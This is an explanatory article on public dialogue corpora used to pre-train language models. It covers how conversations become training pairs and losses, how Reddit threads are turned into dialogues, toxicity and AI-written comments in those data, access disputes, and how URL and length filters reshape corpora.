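# Public dialogue corpora for pre-training language models: what they contain, how they are filtered and where their quality fails

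## What a dialogue corpus is and how a model learns from it

A dialogue corpus is a collection of conversations in text form. Language models are programs that estimate which piece of text is likely to come next, and researchers train them on dialogue corpora so that they can take part in a conversation. Before chat assistants had millions of users whose messages companies logged, many dialogue models learned from a small number of public corpora that appeared between 2017 and 2022. The quality of those corpora matters because a model picks up the habits of the speakers in them. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, point out that a model that generates its answers word by word has to learn to simulate the people in its training conversations.

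Model builders now have other sources of training text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions that users have allowed the company to use, along with text generated by language models. Academic groups also combine real conversations with generated text. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) takes real questions from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write further questions that come before them.

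### Turns, contexts and responses

A dialogue is a sequence of turns by two or more speakers, stored as one record in the corpus. A turn is what one speaker says before another speaks, and it can be one word or several sentences. *Dialog Inpainting* (Dai, Chaganty and colleagues, 2022) represents a dialogue as d = (u₁, u₂, …, u_T), where u₁ is the first turn and T is the number of turns. In many corpora the speakers also have roles. User turns come from the person who seeks help or information, and system turns come from the party that answers, which may be a program or a person playing one.

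In an invented exchange, a customer asks a bicycle shop, "Can you fix a flat tyre?" The shop replies, "Which wheel?" The customer says, "The back one, and I need it by Friday," and the shop answers, "Bring it in tomorrow and it will be ready on Thursday." The exchange has four turns, two from each side.

To train a model on this record, a researcher splits it into pairs, each made up of a context (the turns so far) and a response (the next turn). Every turn except the first, which has no context, can be a response. A dialogue of T turns therefore gives T − 1 pairs, or three in this case.

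| Pair | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 1 | "Which wheel?" |
| 2 | Turns 1 and 2 | "The back one, and I need it by Friday." |
| 3 | Turns 1 to 3 | "Bring it in tomorrow and it will be ready on Thursday." |

The pairs overlap a good deal because all three include the customer's opening question in their context. Long dialogues also yield more pairs than short ones, so a corpus of long dialogues has more influence on training than a corpus with the same number of short dialogues.

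### The response loss

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software splits a text before the model reads it. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word falls into several pieces. "Which wheel?" might give three: "Which", "wheel" and the question mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The loss is the number that training drives down. For one context-response pair it is

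L = − Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | C, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where C is the context, wᵢ is the i-th token of the response, and the sum runs over all the tokens of the response.

Suppose the model reads the customer's question and gives "Which" a probability of 0.2, then "wheel" 0.5, then the question mark 0.9. The probability of the whole response is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.41 with natural logarithms. The first token accounts for 1.61 of that. If training raises its probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.71.

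The loss will not normally reach zero, even on a sound dialogue corpus, because a message can have many good replies and the corpus records only one. In the example, the shop could just as well have asked "Front or back?" Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), who trained a conversational model on Reddit threads in *DialoGPT*, call this a one-to-many problem and think it is more severe in conversation than in translation or summarisation. They also suspect that a model trained this way drifts towards the average of the possible replies, because training favours whatever is most likely.

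The three pairs do not need to be stored separately. Zhang and colleagues join all the turns of a dialogue into one text. The probability of turns 2 to T, given turn 1, is the product of the probabilities of each of these turns given all the turns before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so a single pass over the joined text gives the same total loss as the T − 1 pairs.

### What the model imitates and what it only reads

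The loss has one term for each token of the response and none for the tokens of the context. Text whose tokens count in the loss is the training target, and the model learns to produce it. The context is only input. In the third pair of the bicycle example, the customer's "Friday" affects the probability that the model gives to the shop's "Thursday", and training can improve how the model uses that word. But the loss has no term for "Friday" itself, so this pair doesn't train the model to write it. If the customer had typed "teh back one", this pair would teach the model to answer a misspelt request without teaching it to misspell.

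In the second pair, the customer's turn is the target, so a model that trains on all three pairs learns to play the customer as well as the shop. A researcher who wants only the shop can leave out the second pair or, with the joined text, exclude the customer's turns from the loss. The code that Microsoft released with DialoGPT takes the second approach. It gives each turn a weight of 0 or 1, and a turn with weight 0 adds nothing to the loss. Microsoft counted about 1.8 tokens of source text for every target token in that model's training data. The practice is still in use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models on conversations from the chip maker NVIDIA and computed the loss only on the assistant's responses.

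The same method can train a model to write either side of a dialogue, and some researchers have chosen the user's side. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) describes a research competition in which one task was to predict convincing user turns in subject areas that the model had barely seen. More recently, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) fine-tuned models on WildChat to write the user's turns, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did the same to obtain a simulated user. Other developers have trained assistants on the same logs by using the assistant's turns as targets instead.

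This choice determines how much a flaw in a corpus can affect the model. A badly written turn does most harm as a target, because the loss then trains the model to write like that. In the context it does subtler harm, because the model learns to answer things that real people may never say. The distinction matters particularly for user turns generated by a language model.

Some models learn from dialogues without generating responses. *TOD-BERT* (Wu, Hoi and colleagues, 2020) splits each dialogue at a random turn into a context and a response, and groups these pairs in batches. For each context, the model scores every response in the batch, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the true one. The other contexts' responses serve as wrong answers, so the method needs no human labels. A second loss trains the model to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in the dialogue, so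 the targets can fall in the middle of a turn and come from either speaker. A marker before each turn shows whether the user or the system is speaking.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the limits of ordinary text

In pre-training, a model learns from a large general collection of text. In fine-tuning, it then learns from a small collection specific to one task, such as a few hundred restaurant bookings. Pre-training reduces the need for task-specific data, which is expensive. Dialogue corpora are often used between the two. Wu and colleagues took BERT, a Google model already trained on general text, trained it further on nine corpora of conversations about bookings and similar errands, and only then fine-tuned it for each test. They count the middle stage as pre-training because it prepares the model for many tasks at once. The terms refer to stages of training, so the same type of text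 can be used for either. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on Reddit, while one of the two best teams in the competition that Kim and colleagues describe used Reddit dialogues for fine-tuning.

The middle stage exists because researchers doubted that encyclopedias, books and web pages could teach a model to converse. Serban and colleagues cite linguistic studies which found that spoken language is less formal than written language, carries less information and uses many more pronouns. Face-to-face talk in particular contains many questions. Zhang and colleagues mention that typed chat has abbreviations and errors in spelling and grammar. Earlier work had found that models pre-trained on general text did less well than hoped when fine-tuned directly on conversations, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two kinds of language may be one reason.

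Their own experiment supports the idea. TOD-BERT did better than BERT and GPT-2, which were both trained on general text, at recognising what a user wants, tracking the details of a request, predicting what kind of move the system makes next and picking the right response. It also beat DialoGPT, which was trained on a large amount of Reddit conversation, so the type of dialogue seems to matter too. MultiWOZ, a set of tourist enquiries and one of the four test corpora, had also supplied pre-training data, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity, although Wu and colleagues held back its test dialogues. The other three corpora were new to the model.

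General text can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Reddit both from scratch and starting from GPT-2. Starting from GPT-2 helped the smallest model most, while the larger ones did about as well without it. Extra training on dialogue does not always improve a model. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2022) found in *KPT* that plain response training could make a model worse at including the facts supplied to it.

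### Three kinds of dialogue and six families of corpora

Chit-chat has no goal beyond the talk itself. One colleague says, "I got soaked cycling in again," and another replies, "I gave up and took the bus." A task-oriented dialogue has a practical goal, such as a booking or a repair, as in the exchange with the bicycle shop. Serban and colleagues call systems built for these dialogues goal-driven and note that they usually have a clear measure of success, which is whether the task got done. In an information-seeking dialogue, one side asks questions and the other answers them. One person asks who made air-filled tyres work on bicycles, and the other says it was John Boyd Dunlop, who patented his in 1888. The first then asks, "Was he an engineer?" and the other replies, "No, a vet." The model needs the context, not just the latest turn, to tell that "he" means Dunlop.

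The two colleagues in the first example have interchangeable roles, so a turn by either of them is a reasonable training target. The customer and the shop have different roles, as do the person asking about Dunlop and the one who knows. For those two kinds of dialogue, a researcher has to decide whose turns the model should imitate. A single corpus can contain both interchangeable and different roles. The everyday conversations in *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), for example, include friends discussing their holidays and customers talking to sales staff.

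The three kinds also differ in how easily researchers can get them. Chit-chat is plentiful on social media, although Wu and colleagues find it short, noisy and without specific goals. Task-oriented dialogues take time to collect and label, so each corpus tends to be small. Dai and colleagues find information-seeking dialogue scarce because online forums are full of personal anecdote and opinion, and crowd workers (people hired online for small jobs) rarely know the subject well enough to ask good questions or give full answers.

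Six families of public corpora developed under these conditions. Researchers found two of them online. Kim and colleagues built the Reddit corpus from posts and the comments below them. Li and colleagues crawled DailyDialog from websites where learners of English practise everyday conversation.

Three more families consist of conversations that people were asked to produce. To build the first Taskmaster corpus, Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues (*Taskmaster-1*, 2019) used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the automated system, and also paid crowd workers to write whole dialogues alone. For MetaLWOZ, Kim and colleagues paired crowd workers and had one worker in each pair act as the bot. *Where is the context?* (2020) reports that, for Schema-Guided Dialogue, a schema fixed what each turn had to convey and crowd workers put it into their own words.

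Dai and colleagues built the sixth family, WikiDialog, by taking sentences from Wikipedia as the system turns and having a language model write the user turns between them. Zhu and colleagues pre-trained on all six families together but used only the system turns from WikiDialog.

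## Reddit threads turned into dialogues

Reddit is the only one of the six families in which people wrote to each other of their own accord. The site consists of forums called subreddits, most of them on a single subject. A user starts a discussion with a post, and others comment on the post or on one another's comments, forming a tree with the post at its root.

Researchers valued Reddit mainly for its size. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (2016), an early attempt to use the comment tree as dialogue history, cites a survey of 56 conversational datasets, of which only nine had more than 100,000 conversations and only one had more than five million. According to the paper, Reddit conversations are also more natural than Twitter's because Reddit does not limit message length.

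### From a comment tree to dialogues

A thread's reply tree holds many possible sequences of turns, so researchers have to choose which ones to use. For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues took every path from the original post down to a comment that nobody answered, and made each path one record.

Suppose someone posts "My brakes squeal in the rain." One person replies "Clean the rims" and another replies "Fit new pads". Each of these comments gets three replies, and the discussion ends there, with nine texts in total. The corpus stores each path from the post to a final reply as a dialogue, which gives six dialogues of three turns each, or 18 turns. The post appears six times, each first-level comment three times, and each final reply once.

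The repetition affects training unevenly. The post is always the first turn and so never a target, although the model reads it six times. Each first-level comment is a training target three times, with exactly the same context each time. Half of the 12 target turns are therefore copies of two short pieces of advice. For a whole tree, the total loss is

L = Σ_c n(c) · ℓ(c)

where the sum runs over the comments, ℓ(c) is the loss for producing comment c from everything above it, and n(c) is the number of final replies at or below c. A comment with 500 final replies below it counts 500 times in each pass over the data, and Zhang and colleagues made up to five passes. This gives most weight to comments that drew a lot of replies. Some of those are probably engaging, and others are probably just provocative or early.

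Another method makes one record for each comment, with the thread above it as context. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) used it to train Facebook's BlenderBot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, and *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) uses it too. Each comment is a target exactly once, although the post and early comments recur as context in many records.

| The brake thread | One record per path | One record per comment |
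|---|---|---|
| Records | 6 | 8 |
| Turns stored | 18 | 22 |
| Times the model reads the post | 6 | 8 |
| Target turns | 12 | 8 |
| Times each first-level comment is a target | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who already has a corpus of paths can get the same result by giving every repeated turn a weight of 0 in the loss.

Microsoft's *dstc8-reddit* (2019), the code that builds the Reddit corpus for the competition Kim and colleagues describe, limits the repetition by sampling at most two dialogues from each post. These must start from different first-level comments. No comment can then appear twice and no post more than twice, but most of a large thread goes unused. The code also requires each dialogue to have at least four turns, so it would take nothing from the brake thread.

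Shared openings can also spoil a test set. If a researcher randomly divides paths between training and testing, the same post and early replies may end up in both, and the model will have seen part of the test. Roller and colleagues divided their data by thread, so all the comments on a post stay together. One of Microsoft's validation sets goes further and uses only subreddits and months absent from the training data.

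### Four collections called "Reddit"

Papers often say that a model was trained on "Reddit", but several collections go by that name. The smallest is DSTC8-Reddit, which Microsoft's code builds and which belongs to the six families. It has 5,085,113 training dialogues, and four validation sets bring the total to about 7.9 million. The posts and comments date from November 2017 to October 2018. Kim and colleagues put the number of subreddits at one thousand. Microsoft chose subreddits that had more than 75,000 subscribers and that it considered relatively non-toxic.

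The DialoGPT set covers 2005 to 2017 and contains 147,116,725 paths with 1.8 billion words. That averages about 12 words per path, even though each path has at least two turns. The human replies in Zhang and colleagues' two test sets average about 13 and 19 words. Either most paths are extremely short, or the word count leaves out part of each record.

The BlenderBot set contains 1.5 billion comments up to July 2019, taken from Pushshift, a Reddit archive that a third party maintained. Roller and colleagues count 56.8 billion tokens of responses, or about 38 per record, and 88.8 billion tokens of context, or about 59 per record. They limited the context to 128 tokens, so the model never receives the whole of a long thread.

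*A Repository of Conversational Datasets* starts from 3.68 billion comments in 256 million threads, written between 2015 and 2018. After filtering, 727 million context-response pairs remain, or about one for every five comments.

| Collection | Period | One record is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC8-Reddit | November 2017 to October 2018 | a path of four or more turns, at most two per post | 5,085,113 training dialogues |
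| DialoGPT set | 2005 to 2017 | any path from post to final reply | 147,116,725 paths |
| BlenderBot set | up to July 2019 | a comment with the thread above it | 1.5 billion comments |
| *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* | 2015 to 2018 | a comment with the thread above it | 727 million pairs |

The BlenderBot set has almost 300 times as many records as DSTC8-Reddit, but the records aren't equivalent. A DSTC8-Reddit record has at least four turns and shares no comments with any other record. A BlenderBot record adds one new comment to a context that may appear in many other records. The BlenderBot set also contains many short exchanges, which DSTC8-Reddit leaves out.

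### How far these records are dialogues

Every comment in a path may have a different author, although the path looks like a conversation. Roller and colleagues describe their Reddit data as group discussions rather than direct two-way conversation. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) searched Reddit for chains of 3 to 100 comments with exactly two authors. Between July 2019 and December 2022, it found 2,305,775 such chains, containing 16.9 million comments. Users wrote 3.68 billion comments from 2015 to 2018, over 200 times as many. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the search left out very short exchanges, but it suggests that sustained talk between two people is a very small part of the site.

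Users of DSTC8-Reddit can't pick out the two-person exchanges because Microsoft's file format stores each dialogue as a plain list of turns and leaves the field for the speaker's identity empty. If someone asks about noisy brakes and the third turn is "I tried that and it got worse", a reader of the file can't tell whether the same person or a stranger wrote it. A model trained on many such records may have trouble keeping track of who has said what about themselves.

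Most paths are also short. *Find the Conversation Killers* (2017) studied 83,097 threads with at least one reply, posted in political subreddits between 2007 and 2009, and found that their lengths roughly follow a power law, with many short threads and few long ones. *Re3Dial* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that most dialogues in existing pre-training corpora have fewer than three turns. It bases this claim on each corpus's published average length, but an average doesn't show how many dialogues are that short. DSTC8-Reddit is an exception because its dialogues have at least four turns.

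Wen and colleagues also tested whether short dialogues limit a model's performance. They started with five million Chinese social-media dialogues averaging 2.2 turns. For each one, they used a search program to find another dialogue that could plausibly follow it, attached it to the end, and repeated the process up to five times. They trained the search program by cutting real dialogues in two and having it match each first half with its second. The rebuilt corpus averaged 11.6 turns per dialogue.

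They then trained one model on the original corpus and another on the rebuilt one, and tested both on Chinese conversations of 16 to 20 turns. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For models trained from scratch, perplexity fell from 106.7 to 83.1 on the first test, from 309.8 to 199.7 on the second and from 164.0 to 124.8 on the third. The gains were much smaller for models that had already been trained on other text. On the first test, for example, their perplexity fell from 12.95 to 11.94. Longer contexts seem to help even when a program has stitched them together, but the experiment can't show how much better real long dialogues would be.

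Two dialogues from the same thread both begin with the original post, so joining them produces a conversation that repeats it. Wen and colleagues suspected that this repetition would teach a model to copy its context, so they rejected any candidate that repeated a whole turn or shared more than ten consecutive words with the dialogue so far.

In *Automatic Generation of Large-scale Multi-turn Dialogues from Reddit*, Huryn, Hutsell and Choi developed four methods for rearranging a post and its comments into a multi-turn dialogue. Their best method scored 36.3% higher than their simplest for appropriateness. They used it on ten subreddits to produce 10,098 dialogues, which is tiny for a Reddit corpus.

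Much of what Reddit users discuss is also missing from the text. According to *Conversing by Reading* (2019), a typical post is a title with a link to a news or background article, and the comments are about the article. A model trained on the comments alone gets people's reactions without the article they are reacting to, and may learn to make confident remarks about facts that nothing in the context supports. *Conversing by Reading* gives the model the article too. Some filters remove every record that contains a link, but this doesn't supply the missing article.

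Photographs cause the same problem, because a comment such as "Love the colour!" makes very little sense without the picture of the jumper it describes. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared advice forums with hobby forums, where people often post pictures of things they have made. Only 21% of the hobby posts sampled from 2021 and 2022 had 200 or more characters of body text, against 54% of the advice posts.

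Many of the human replies on Reddit are poor examples of conversation. Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare human replies with DialoGPT's, and the workers sometimes preferred the replies from a version of the model that chose among several candidates. The researchers suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes the workers didn't know.

The branching is useful for testing, though, because it provides several human replies to the same context. Zhang and colleagues used posts with six or more replies to build a test set of 2,208 contexts, with five replies as reference answers and the sixth as a measure of human performance.

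### Who is speaking

The choice of subreddits determines whose speech the model learns, and a few large ones can dominate the data. Microsoft set aside 80 of its 1,000 subreddits for validation, and these supply about 19% of the dialogues from the first ten months. Zhang and colleagues excluded many subreddits that were likely to contain offensive language, while Roller and colleagues kept all except those known not to be in English.

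Roller and colleagues measured how much offensive language remained, using a list of unsafe words and a classifier trained to recognise unsafe messages. The word list flagged 12.9% of the human replies in their Reddit validation data, and the classifier flagged 18.5%. In ConvAI2, a set of conversations between crowd workers who were getting to know each other, the figures were 0.32% and 3.8%.

Models trained on Reddit pick up this language. The classifier flagged 17.8% of a small Reddit-trained model's replies to Reddit contexts and 12.1% of its replies to the much politer ConvAI2 contexts, so much of the problem persisted outside Reddit. Further training on crowd workers' conversations reduced these rates to 9.5% for Reddit and 1.6% for ConvAI2. The small model was trained on a less filtered version of the Reddit data than the larger BlenderBot models, so its figures may overstate the problem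 for them.

Bots write some of the comments on Reddit. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) sorts them into 18 types and follows their activity over time. It attributes a spike in May 2018 largely to a bot that posted information about anime, and another in May 2019 mainly to a bot that generated dialogue in the style of Shakespeare. The number of active bots has since fallen. The period covered by DSTC8-Reddit includes the first spike, and that of the BlenderBot set includes both. Both collections were filtered to remove bots, but a filter that relies on a list of known accounts misses any bot that isn't on it.

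Deleted comments leave gaps in the tree, so Roller and colleagues drop any comment that its author or a moderator has removed, along with everything below it. If the person who wrote "Clean the rims" had deleted the comment, its three replies would disappear from the corpus too. This only works for deletions made before the archive copied the comments, so a comment deleted later stays in every corpus that already contains it.

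Most Reddit users write under invented names, but what they write can still identify them. Ibrahim and Zaki decided not to collect the posting histories of individual accounts, because their sample included forums for grief, abuse and personal crisis and they saw a serious risk of re-identification. They also kept no text after scoring it. A pre-training corpus has to keep the text, and the empty identity field in Microsoft's format does not remove names, places or illnesses that people mention in their comments.

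### AI-written comments since 2022

The four collections above end between 2017 and 2019, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is reasonable to treat everything in them except the bots' text as human-written. It is harder to tell whether text in newer copies of Reddit is human-written, because AI-text detectors work worst on short comments.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) trained a detector and applied it to Reddit text from January 2022 to July 2024. The detector flagged about 1.3% of the text written before ChatGPT, less than the 1.7% of human writing it flags by mistake. The share rose after ChatGPT's release but stayed lower than on Medium and Quora.

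In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) measured the share of AI-written comments in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if a detector gave a probability of at least 99%. The highest monthly shares were 8.46% in a forum for teenagers, 7.69% in one about men's fashion and 6.33% in one for science questions, while a politics forum never went above 1.28%. About 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share.

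Some comments that the detector flagged as machine-written were posted on the teenagers' forum before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues describe these comments as repetitive and unpunctuated and think older text generators produced them. The detector may also have mistaken some teenagers' writing for a machine's.

The study's bigger limitation for dialogue corpora is comment length. La Cava and colleagues scored only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of the 38 million they collected. The BlenderBot rules drop comments of more than 128 tokens, so they would have removed every comment in which the study measured AI use.

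Ibrahim and Zaki included shorter texts, down to 200 characters, and reported on 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They first tested their detectors on replies that four language models wrote to real Reddit posts. They measured the chance that a detector scores a machine-written text higher than a human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their better detector reached 0.94 for comments by GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2, released in 2026.

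With these tools they found no greater rise in AI-written comments in advice forums than in hobby forums. For posts, the rise was two to three percentage points greater in advice forums. Both results come from comparing one group of forums with the other, so an equal increase in both wouldn't show up. Ibrahim and Zaki say they can't tell what share of Reddit's posts is machine-written.

The evidence therefore sets no upper limit on the share of short, recent comments written by AI, and the samples end in November 2025. Comments from before December 2022 are a much safer source of human-written Reddit text.

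### Access since 2023

Most researchers got their Reddit data from third parties, on terms that were never very firm. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a review of the field, noted that most social-media data could not be redistributed and that datasets built from it shrink over time. This is one reason to publish code instead of text. Kim and colleagues gave the competition's teams a program so that they would all use the same corpus. The program downloads Pushshift's files, needs about 210 gigabytes of disk space and takes one to three days to run.

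In 2023 Reddit began to charge for heavy use of its API, the interface programs use to request its data, and that May it withdrew Pushshift's access. Many forums restricted posting in protest that summer. Ibrahim and Zaki found that, from June to August, posting in advice forums rose about 40% relative to hobby forums. A corpus that includes those months will have an unusual mix of subjects.

Reddit has also sold access to its content, signing licensing deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. It has sued companies too, including Anthropic, which it accuses of using bots to copy its forums to train Claude, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state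 court. Her order decides only where the case will be heard. Rijo points out, however, that fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not breach-of-contract claims.

In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several web-data collectors, including SerpApi. The suit concerns Reddit posts taken from Google's search results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss it (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The case was still pending in November.

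The technology writer Mike Masnick objects that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, that SerpApi took the material from Google, not Reddit, and that the companies Reddit sued were not parties to its deal with Google. He made a similar argument in Techdirt when Reddit filed the suit (*Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet*, 2025). The two lawsuits have not settled what companies may do with Reddit's text.

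Researchers can still get the data. La Cava and colleagues worked with Pushshift files that run to December 2024, and Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, a publicly searchable archive that continues Pushshift's collection. Rebuilding an old corpus is harder. The script from *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* should produce identical output from identical input, but that requires the same copy of the archive, including comments that users have since deleted. DSTC8-Reddit is the easiest of the four to check because Microsoft published the exact number of dialogues in the training set and in each validation set. Researchers can compare these totals with what the code produces from a surviving copy of the 2017 and 2018 files. Rebuilding the BlenderBot set would also require the same lists of known bots and non-English subreddits.

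## Filtering out URLs, overlong turns and other unwanted text

Raw Reddit threads contain links, pasted articles, spam and replies in other languages, and researchers remove much of this before they train a model. They use short lists of rules that a program can apply to the text without analysing its meaning. Nearly every list includes rules about URLs and length. Two lists with the same length limit can still produce very different corpora, because one may delete only the overlong turn while the other deletes the whole dialogue.

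### What links and long turns do to a model

Suppose a reply reads "This video shows how" and ends with the video's URL. If the reply is a training target, the loss includes every token of the URL, even the random characters that identify the video. The model can't predict those characters from the context. It can learn that a URL belongs there and what URLs look like, but not which one is right, so it learns to make up links.

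A reply that contains a link, like a comment on a linked article, depends on a page missing from the model's input. A link in the context does less damage because the model doesn't learn to write it, though a long address can use up dozens of tokens of limited input.

Long turns cause different problems. Some are pasted lyrics, error logs or articles rather than conversation. Others are monologues, which have a large effect on training because the loss is summed over tokens. In the Reddit data that Zhu and colleagues used, a turn averages about 15 tokens, so a 300-token turn adds as many terms to the loss as 20 average turns. Models also read only a fixed number of tokens. Roller and colleagues apply their 128-token limit to the response as well as the context. Truncating the context can remove the question that the response answers, and truncating the response can cut it off mid-sentence.

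Researchers rarely justify these rules. Roller and colleagues say only that their list should give "a cleaner training signal", while Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give no reason for their URL rules.

### Turn, pair or whole dialogue

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes the rules Google used to filter trees of social-media messages for its Meena chatbot. If a message breaks a rule, the program deletes it and every reply below it. Roller and colleagues do the same for BlenderBot. *PLATO-2* (2020), on a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, also does this and repeats most of Meena's rules. Zhang and colleagues delete the whole record instead, as do Zhu and colleagues.

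Other researchers try to keep more of the text. *Semantic-based Pre-training for Dialogue Understanding* (Bai, Song and Zhang, 2022) replaces each URL with a marker and keeps the rest of the turn. *EVA* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Chinese chatbot, deletes only the URL. *PANGU-BOT* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2022), also about a Chinese chatbot, deletes the whole turn containing the URL but keeps the rest of the dialogue.

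| Source and model | Text with a URL | Length limit | Text over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DialoGPT | delete the whole record | 200 words for context and response together | delete the whole record |
| *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Meena | delete the turn and all replies below it | 128 tokens per turn | delete the turn and all replies below it |
| Roller and colleagues, BlenderBot | delete the turn and all replies below it | 128 tokens per turn | delete the turn and all replies below it |
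| *PLATO-2* | delete the turn and all replies below it | 128 tokens or 1,024 characters per turn | delete the turn and all replies below it |
| Zhu and colleagues, KPT | delete the whole dialogue (Reddit only) | 256 tokens per turn (Reddit and WikiDialog) | delete the whole dialogue |
| Bai and colleagues | replace the address with a marker | 150 words or 15 turns per dialogue | delete the whole dialogue |
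| Mi and colleagues, PanGu-Bot | delete the turn | 100 characters per turn | delete the whole dialogue |
| Zhou and colleagues, EVA | delete the address only | 30 turns per dialogue, plus an unstated limit on the response | split the dialogue at 30 turns; delete it if the response is too long |

Zhang and colleagues state their rules for a source (the context) and a target (the response). But each of their records is a whole path through a thread, so a link anywhere in the path removes the entire record. Splitting each dialogue into context-response pairs before applying the same rule would keep the pairs that end before the link.

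An invented thread shows how much the choice of unit matters. One person asks, "How do I stop my chain rusting over winter?" Another answers, "Wipe it dry and oil it after every wet ride." A third writes, "This page compares the products," and adds a link. The fourth turn, 300 tokens long (about 225 words), describes one cyclist's winter maintenance in detail. Nobody else replies, so the thread is a single path. For the two Chinese lists, the thread is assumed to be in Chinese.

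| Rules | What survives | What would survive if turn 4 were short |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | nothing | nothing |
| Zhu and colleagues | nothing | nothing |
| *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Roller and colleagues, *PLATO-2* | turns 1 and 2 | turns 1 and 2 |
| Bai and colleagues | nothing | all four turns, with a marker in turn 3 |
| Mi and colleagues | nothing | turns 1, 2 and 4 |
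| Zhou and colleagues | all four turns without the address, or nothing if 300 tokens is "too long" | all four turns without the address |

Each method damages dialogues in a different way. If the short fourth turn is "Thanks, the wax worked for me," Mi and colleagues' rules place it after the advice about oil, so the model is trained on a reply that thanks someone for wax nobody mentioned. Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, turn 3 introduces a comparison that is missing. The marker is the most accurate record because it shows that something was there, and if a trained model writes the marker, a program can easily detect and remove it. Deleting a turn with everything below it avoids broken dialogues but discards the harmless fourth turn. Deleting the whole dialogue also loses the good question and answer at the top.

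Links near the top of a comment tree remove the most data. A link in a first-level comment with 50 replies below it removes 51 turns from the BlenderBot data, and every path through that comment from the DialoGPT data. A link in the post itself removes the whole thread. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Roller and colleagues say whether the address attached to a link post counts as part of its text. This matters a good deal because a typical Reddit post is a headline with a link.

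### Why whole-dialogue rules favour short dialogues

If each turn independently contains a link with probability p, a dialogue of T turns contains none with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p were 5%, a value assumed only for illustration, a rule that deletes every dialogue containing a link would keep about 90% of two-turn dialogues but only 66% of eight-turn ones.

If each turn in a dialogue of T turns independently has probability p of containing a link, a rule that deletes a turn with a link and all the replies below it keeps turn k only if that turn and the k − 1 turns above it have no link. The expected share of turns it keeps is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ for k from 1 to T, which falls as T grows. A rule that deletes only the turn with the link keeps an expected 1 − p of turns at every length, or 95% when p is 5%.

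| Turns in the dialogue | Turns kept if the rule deletes the whole dialogue | Turns kept if it deletes the turn and the replies below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 4 | 81% | 88% |
| 8 | 66% | 80% |
| 15 | 46% | 68% |

Deleting whole dialogues therefore changes the make-up of a corpus as well as its size. If half the dialogues had two turns and half had eight, the eight-turn dialogues would make up 42% of those left after filtering. Links in real dialogues probably cluster, since one request for evidence can prompt several in a row. If so, the same number of links would cause fewer dialogues to be deleted, and more long ones would remain than the table indicates.

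Limits on total length also restrict turn length. A 15-turn dialogue can meet Bai and colleagues' 150-word limit only if its turns average ten words or fewer. They sampled 10 million Reddit dialogues from *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* and kept 5,864,254 (59%), which average about 68 words. They didn't remove dialogues for containing URLs, but they did remove those with special markers or more than ten non-English tokens. They don't report how many dialogues each rule removed.

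It is harder to tell how many dialogues Zhu and colleagues' filters removed, because they don't report the number. They used 1.4 million Reddit dialogues, while the DSTC8-Reddit training set has about 5.1 million, and they don't mention sampling the Reddit data.

Splitting long conversations avoids these losses. Under Zhou and colleagues' 30-turn rule, a 70-turn conversation becomes three or more pieces, and every turn stays in the corpus. However, every piece after the first lacks the turns that led up to it. This matters because longer contexts helped the models that Wen and colleagues trained from scratch, but it probably affects few dialogues, since those in EVA's corpus average only 2.1 turns.

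### DialoGPT's other rules

Zhang and colleagues apply the URL rule and the 200-word limit to the whole record, but their other text rules only to the response. An offensive context can therefore stay in the corpus, and the model receives it as input without being trained to generate it.

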